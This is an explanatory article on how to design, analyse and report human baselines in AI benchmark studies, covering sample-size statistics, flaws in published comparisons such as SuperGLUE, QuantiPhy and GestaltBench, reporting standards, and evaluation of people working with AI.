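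Longer tasks make a human baseline far more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is more time than all the human attempts in the 2025 study took combined. If half of the new attempts failed, as on the longer tasks in 2025, METR would need about twice as many attempts to get two successful times per task. Even then, by the March note's figures, an estimate would have only about an 80% chance of being within a factor of two.

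Recruitment is an obstacle as well as cost. Few people have the skill to complete a 32-hour specialist task, and those who do must be willing to spend most of a week on an artificial exercise. For a baseline of unaided people, they must also work without the AI tools that many programmers now use every day, which may make them slower than programmers were a few years ago.

Open-ended tasks need skilled markers too. When different maintainers scored the same software repairs in the 2025 study, their scores correlated at 88–91%, while different contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%. A contractor who is good enough to attempt a task may therefore lack the skill to mark it.

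### The five fastest solvers on Project Euler

Public records are a cheaper source of human times. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used a website where people solve mathematical problems using both reasoning and programming. The site records how long after a problem's publication each registered user first submits the right answer. For each of 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times.

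Holmes and Schmitt used only the five fastest solvers because times are measured from a problem's publication. Someone who first opens a problem a day later and solves it in an hour appears to have taken 25 hours. The five fastest probably started almost at once, but they are also exceptionally quick, so Holmes and Schmitt warn that their times are likely to be shorter than those of strong solvers in general.

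The difference could be large. If 100 people started a problem immediately and all eventually solved it, with times that varied as much as those of METR's contractors, the five fastest would take about a fifth as long as the typical solver. The strongest models in the study had 50% horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours, but these might have been much longer if METR had timed its usual contractors on the same problems.

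Holmes and Schmitt count failed attempts when they measure a model's effort, but not when they measure a person's. For a model, they add up the text it generates in all its attempts at a problem and divide by the number of successes. Otherwise, they point out, a model that guessed a plan and quickly gave up when it was wrong would look very efficient. The same objection applies to the human times, but the website doesn't record the hours people spent on problems they never solved.

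They also tested a prediction, based on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that models' effort would grow faster than people's as problems got harder. For 20 of 25 models, it grew more slowly. When a problem took people ten times as long, GPT-5.4 generated only about 4.4 times as much text. Part of this difference may come from random errors in the human baseline times, which make such a relationship look flatter than it is. The calculation also leaves out problems that a model solved less than half the time.

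Some of the fastest solvers may have used AI, since models could already solve many of these problems when they appeared. This would make the human times too short. If people used a model whenever it could solve a problem, the problems that are easy for AI would have short "human" times, however hard they are for an unaided person. Human time would then seem to predict AI success partly because AI had produced some of the human times. METR can check its contractors' screens for AI use, but Holmes and Schmitt had only submission times.

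## How to design, analyse and report a human baseline

Most faults in a human baseline are easy to prevent before anyone takes the test, but often impossible to repair afterwards. Holmes and Schmitt, for example, can't find out now which of the fastest Project Euler solvers used AI. A good baseline therefore depends on making decisions in the right order, starting with what the researchers want to claim.

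### Eight steps

1. Write the claim before testing anyone. It should state the people, the task, the conditions and the score, and what result would count against it. Researchers who choose a comparison group after seeing the scores can often find one that the model beats.
2. Recruit from the population in the claim. A model that beats medical students hasn't beaten doctors. A job title is weak evidence of skill, so a short separate skill test is worth adding.
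3. Run a pilot, then train the participants on items that won't appear in the test. The pilot shows whether people understand the instructions and how much their scores differ, which determines how many people the study needs. Training prevents errors such as Karpathy's forgotten categories.
4. Set pay, tools and time to suit the claim. Pay should reward correct answers without making it profitable to give up, as METR's scheme did. People should have the tools they would use at work, and for questions about pictures they should normally read the question first and look for as long as they like.
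5. Give people and the model the same items, instructions and answer options, and mark both by the same rule. Otherwise the test itself may produce part of the gap. If some conditions have to differ, the report should list them, and Funke and colleagues' checklist helps to find them in perception studies.
6. Have reviewers recheck disputed answers without knowing who gave them, along with a random sample of answers that matched the key. Rechecking only one side's apparent mistakes can reverse the result.
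7. Repeat the test on newly collected items. The model may have met the old ones in training, and a lead on familiar photographs can vanish on new ones.
8. Publish each participant's answer to each item, without names. Other researchers can then calculate a majority vote, run a paired test or rescore everyone when the answer key changes. Nobody can do this for AT&T's 1991 baseline on postal digits, because neither author could produce the report.

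### How many images a paired test needs

Suppose a pilot suggests that only the person is right on 4% of images and only the model is right on 2%. The person is then two percentage points more accurate. If b and c are these two shares, the number of images that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

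The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With b = 0.04 and c = 0.02, n is about 1,170 images. We would expect only one side to be right on roughly 70 of those images, and the person to be right on about 47 of those 70.

Testing the person and the model on the same images reduces the number of images needed. If the person's accuracy is 95% and the model's is 93%, and they classify different images, each needs about 2,200 images to have the same chance of detecting the difference as in a paired test. Even a paired test needs many images to detect a small difference. If only the person were right on 3.5% of images and only the model on 2.5%, the difference would be one point instead of two, and the study would need about 4,700 images.

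A study of this size can show that one particular person is more accurate than the model, but not that people in general are, however many images it uses.

### Why more images cannot replace more people

The five trained people whom Shankar and colleagues tested on ImageNet scored 91.9%, 94.7%, 96.2%, 95.7% and 97.3%. Their mean is 95.2% and the standard deviation s between them is 2.05 points. With n people, the 95% interval for the group mean is

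mean ± t × s / √n

where t is 2.78 for five people. (It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of s.) The interval runs from about 92.6% to 97.7%. A model that scores 95.5% is well inside it, so these data can't show whether the model is better or worse than the average person trained in this way. The calculation also treats the five as a random sample of such people, although they were the study's own authors.

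Each person classified 1,000 images. As in the experiments on distorted images, more items per person would reduce the part that chance plays in each score, but not the differences in skill between people. If σ is the standard deviation of people's true accuracies, p is their average accuracy and m is the number of images each person classifies, then approximately

standard error of the mean = √[(σ² + p(1 − p)/m) / n]

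For these five people, chance explains only about a ninth of the variance. The table shows what other designs would achieve if people differed as much as these five did.

| Design | Total answers | 95% interval around the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1,000 images each | 5,000 | ± 2.5 points |
| 5 people, unlimited images | Unlimited | ± 2.4 points |
| 20 people, 250 images each | 5,000 | ± 1.1 points |
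| 20 people, 1,000 images each | 20,000 | ± 1.0 point |

Spreading the same 5,000 answers over 20 people would make the interval less than half as wide, while giving the original five people a million images each would hardly change it. The obstacle is training, because each of the five practised for about two months and 20 people would need four times as much in total. Even 20 people would be too few to detect a gap as small as this one. If the human mean stayed at 95.2%, it would take about 140 people for the interval to exclude 95.5%.

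Estimating a model's percentile requires still more people. The model that scored 95.5% beat two of the five people, or 40%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people it would beat runs from 5% to 85%. To claim with 95% confidence that a model is above the 99th percentile, researchers would need about 300 randomly chosen people, and the model would have to beat all of them.

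### What went wrong in the language benchmarks

Programs outscored people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Declerck and colleagues traced how SuperGLUE's creators and others had obtained the human scores and found departures from nearly every step above.

People and programs rarely answered the same set of questions. For most tasks, programs answered the full test set while people answered 100 randomly chosen questions, which was about 3% of the test set for BoolQ. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, people answered 500 of 3,000 questions. Testing people on a subset is reasonable to save money, but the program's score should then come from the same subset, which also makes a paired test possible.

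Selection and pay also varied by task. On six tasks, crowd workers had to score at or above the median in a training round to take part, and they earned $23.75 an hour. The sentence task admitted anyone who got at least 65% of 20 practice examples right, and paid $17. The pay for MultiRC, a reading task, is unknown. SuperGLUE's overall human score therefore averages results from groups that different researchers selected, paid and scored in different ways.

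Some of the answer keys were wrong. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the keyed answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is correct in the key and "The object's mass" is incorrect. A program may learn such errors from training data, but a careful reader will be marked wrong.

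Declerck and colleagues conclude that the comparisons favour machines. Low pay for workers and faulty answer keys do favour machines, but admitting only the better half of the workers and then taking a majority vote favours people. Nobody has measured which effects are larger. They accept that their evidence doesn't show that people are still better than the programs.

### Where the published proposals disagree

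Declerck and colleagues recommend paying and training participants properly, describing who they were, and publishing their individual answers. Three later proposals make some of the same recommendations but differ on whom to test and what to publish.

AI companies test whether their models could help someone to make chemical or biological weapons, and often compare the results with experts' scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a company should report about such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. For a human baseline, the minimum is the number of people, their qualifications, a summary of their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. Full credit also requires:

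- how the company recruited them, and any bias this may have introduced
- the uncertainty around the human score, and the reason for choosing that summary
- differences between the human test and the AI's
- how the company motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question

All of this must be in the company's own report, even if it has already appeared elsewhere. The standard covers only the reporting, so a company that tested three unmotivated students could earn full credit by disclosing it, though readers would then know how weak the baseline was. A weak baseline makes the model look more capable. In a test for dangerous abilities, this leads the company to overstate the risk, whereas in an advertisement it would make the product look better than it is.

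To measure progress towards general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues propose building a profile of each AI system by comparing it with educated adults on ten abilities, such as memory, attention and social understanding. Both sides would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. Sharing tools keeps the comparison equal, but the tools can change what a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical facts no longer measures memory if the system can search the web, even if people can search it too. Burnell and colleagues also say that such profiles can't replace tests of a system in the job it will do.

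The whole world population is the reference group for Romero and colleagues, who put questions on a logarithmic scale. If a share p of the world's people would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1 and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. The base has to be estimated separately for each ability, because the existing scales they started from are uneven. On questions that mainly demand attention, one step up the old scale cut the estimated success rate to about a seventeenth, while on comprehension it made almost no difference.

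The weak point is p, which a language model extrapolates. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 points, compared with about 7 when using the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The models' TIMSS estimates correlated less strongly with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted rates did (about 0.83), so the adjustment seems to have made those figures worse.

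Extrapolating to the world population is harder than either check, because in both checks the subgroup was part of the full group. Small errors also matter more at the top of the scale. If 1% of people can answer a question and the model estimates 4%, the level falls from 2 to 1.4. For now, the method is more useful for showing how unrepresentative a sample might be than for declaring that a system is above the human level.

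| Proposal | Comparison group | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Declerck and colleagues | Trained and well-paid annotators, fully described | Scores with every individual answer |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Usually experts in the field | Summary score with its uncertainty |
| Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Percentage outperformed, for each ability |
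| Romero and colleagues | World population, by estimation | Level on a logarithmic scale |

These groups suit different claims. A company that wants to know whether its model can replace a virologist's advice needs a baseline of virologists, because a sample of educated adults would be almost no help. A broad sample is better for a claim about human abilities in general, because a handful of experts would make the baseline too high.

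The proposals also disagree about how much to publish. Burnell and colleagues want the questions kept private, because a model may train on public ones, and want an independent auditor to check the results. McCaslin and colleagues let companies withhold dangerous details if an outside body has seen them. Both positions seem to conflict with publishing every answer, but a company can number the questions, publish which ones each anonymous participant got right, and show the questions themselves only to the auditor. The published results are enough for nearly all the calculations above.

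Declerck and colleagues would also require a system to be able to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it. The second approach is better for claims about performance. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without having to explain its moves, and Declerck and colleagues note that a system's explanation often doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. Explanations matter more for deciding whether to trust a system on problems unlike those in the test.

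### QuantiPhy: a close result from an unknown number of people

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests physical estimation from short videos. A typical task is to estimate how fast a car is moving two seconds into the clip, given the car's length. *QuantiPhy* tested 21 models on 3,355 questions and recruited undergraduates, graduate students and PhD researchers for the human baseline.

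The published results leave it unclear whether people or models did better. In the main table, people averaged 55.6% and the best model, ChatGPT-5.1, scored 53.1%. But according to an appendix, the average person did not do better than the models. The table averages across four kinds of question and the appendix averages across participants, which may explain the difference. The appendix also reports that the best people were clearly ahead, at about 72%.

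By following the third step of the procedure, the researchers would have learned that they needed many participants to detect a gap of two or three points. The paper calls the sample modest but doesn't give its size. If there were ten participants and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval around their average would extend about 7 points either way, so the gap in the table could easily be due to chance.

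The best people's lead is more convincing, but luck probably inflates it. Each person watched 18 videos and answered one to three questions on each. If ten equally good people answered 36 questions each, and scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 40 points, the top scorer would on average finish about 10 points above the mean by luck alone. The actual top scores were about 17 points above the mean.

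People and models also worked under different conditions and were marked differently. People could replay a video and use any method they liked, but they could jump only to whole seconds, so someone asked for a ball's speed at 1.5 seconds couldn't jump straight to that moment. The models received every frame. The models' main scores exclude questions on which a model gave no usable number in five tries.

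The paper defines the score in two ways. Both award a tenth of a point for each of ten error limits that an answer meets, but the limits differ, so an answer that is wrong by a third earns 60% under the main text's definition and 40% under the appendix's. Publishing the individual answers would let others recalculate all the scores under one definition. Until then, a defensible claim is that ChatGPT-5.1 scored about as well as the average of a technically trained group who had to judge the videos by eye.

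### GestaltBench: a large gap from seven people

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise things hidden in pictures, such as an animal drawn in text characters or a word formed by the objects in a scene. The best of 11 models averaged 29.7% across 12 kinds of picture. Seven people, none of them authors, averaged 66.4%.

Seven people are enough to conclude that humans score higher on average than the best model. The standard deviation between people would have to be about 40 points for the interval around the human average to include the model's score. Some people would then recognise nearly everything and others nearly nothing, which is hard to believe of a group that solved most of the pictures. The researchers also fixed the accepted answers before testing and marked people and models by the same rules.

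The study is weaker in its test items, because the people answered only 120 questions between them, 60 each, while the models' main scores come from 2,813. Three of the models also took one of the 60-question forms and scored 18% to 30%, against 67% for the two people who took it. This check confirms that the questions weren't unusually easy, but with only two people it adds little evidence about how well people perform.

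Pu and colleagues also discarded pictures that people couldn't recognise, keeping 321 of 800 candidate animals drawn in text characters. This filtering suits a test of what models miss, but it guarantees that human scores will be fairly high, much as Ullman and colleagues' choice of crops guaranteed a human recognition gap. A model that could read some of the discarded pictures would get no credit.

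Seven people are too few to set a human baseline for a single kind of picture. On pictures of animals reduced to black and white patches, the best of 11 models scored 88.2%, the average model 76.6%, and people 71.4%. The human score comes from 25 correct answers out of 35, so its 95% interval runs from about 56% to 86%, even ignoring differences between people. In a second test, with four puzzles made from such pictures, three models also did better than people, solving 83% compared with 57%. The models may well be better at this task, but we need a larger human sample before claiming that they are superhuman.

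The paper doesn't say how the researchers recruited or paid the seven people, or how much time those people had. Its main result is sound, but it would not meet McCaslin and colleagues' minimum standard for reporting time.

### When a small or estimated baseline is enough

Expert baselines are expensive and can still be imprecise. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with a hypothetical study in which 15 experts work for up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, for a total of as much as $24,000 before bonuses. The experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so the study could not distinguish a model scoring 70% from them.

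Researchers can spend less on a baseline when they expect a large gap, as in *GestaltBench*, or when they only need to know whether people can do a task at all, since one person's success is enough to show that. Researchers can also test many people on a few items each if training is short.

Sometimes it makes sense not to run a human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues accept two main reasons: the test would be too costly, illegal or unsafe for people, or its result would be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or weaker models have already far exceeded experts. A company should then give readers another point of comparison. It could ask a panel of specialists, over several rounds of discussion, what score would be worrying, or it could compare the model with a stronger one. Comparing models is inexpensive, but if every developer shows only that its model is no worse than the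 last, models across the field can gradually pass a dangerous level without anyone noticing.

The evidence should determine the wording:

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| One trained person | "More accurate than one trained person on these items" |
| A few people, model outside the interval for their mean | "Above the average of this group" |
| A few people, model inside the interval | "Not distinguishable from the average of this group" |
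| A random sample of several hundred people | "Above a stated percentile of this population" |
| An estimate by experts or a language model | "Above an estimated human score", with the method |
| An assumed human score | No claim about measured human performance |

"Not distinguishable" doesn't mean equal. With five people, it may only mean that the study was too small.

### Measuring people who work with AI

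Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that contests between people and AI steer developers towards systems that replace people, and that evaluations should instead measure how much more people can achieve with an AI than without it. These evaluations would record the quality and speed of the joint work, whether people learn from it, whether they rely on the AI when they should, and how well people and AI recover from misunderstandings.

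A system's score alone is a poor guide to how well people perform with its help. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which making an AI as accurate as possible could make the human-AI team worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. They also describe a study by Chen and Chan on creative work. Non-experts who asked a language model for feedback on their own drafts came closer to expert quality, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them.

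Recruiting new participants for every version of a model would be expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Cheap tests of the AI alone would screen for basic abilities, tests with simulated users would help developers improve how it works with people, and tests with real participants would follow shortly before release. They concede that simulated users probably show less fatigue, bias and variety than real people. They also accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, must pass strict tests on their own.

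Their argument is persuasive for tools that people will use at work, but it doesn't remove the need for a human baseline. Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly alone, an AI diagnoses 90%, and doctors with the AI diagnose 86%. The AI has raised the doctors' accuracy by six points, but the doctors have also overruled it when it was right. Detecting both effects requires testing the doctors alone, the AI alone, and the doctors with the AI.

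A study can collect all three scores with modest extra effort. Each participant does half of the cases with the AI and half without, and the researchers assign cases to the halves at random. Scores on the cases without the AI form the human baseline. Because the same people work under both conditions, differences in their skill largely cancel out of the comparison.
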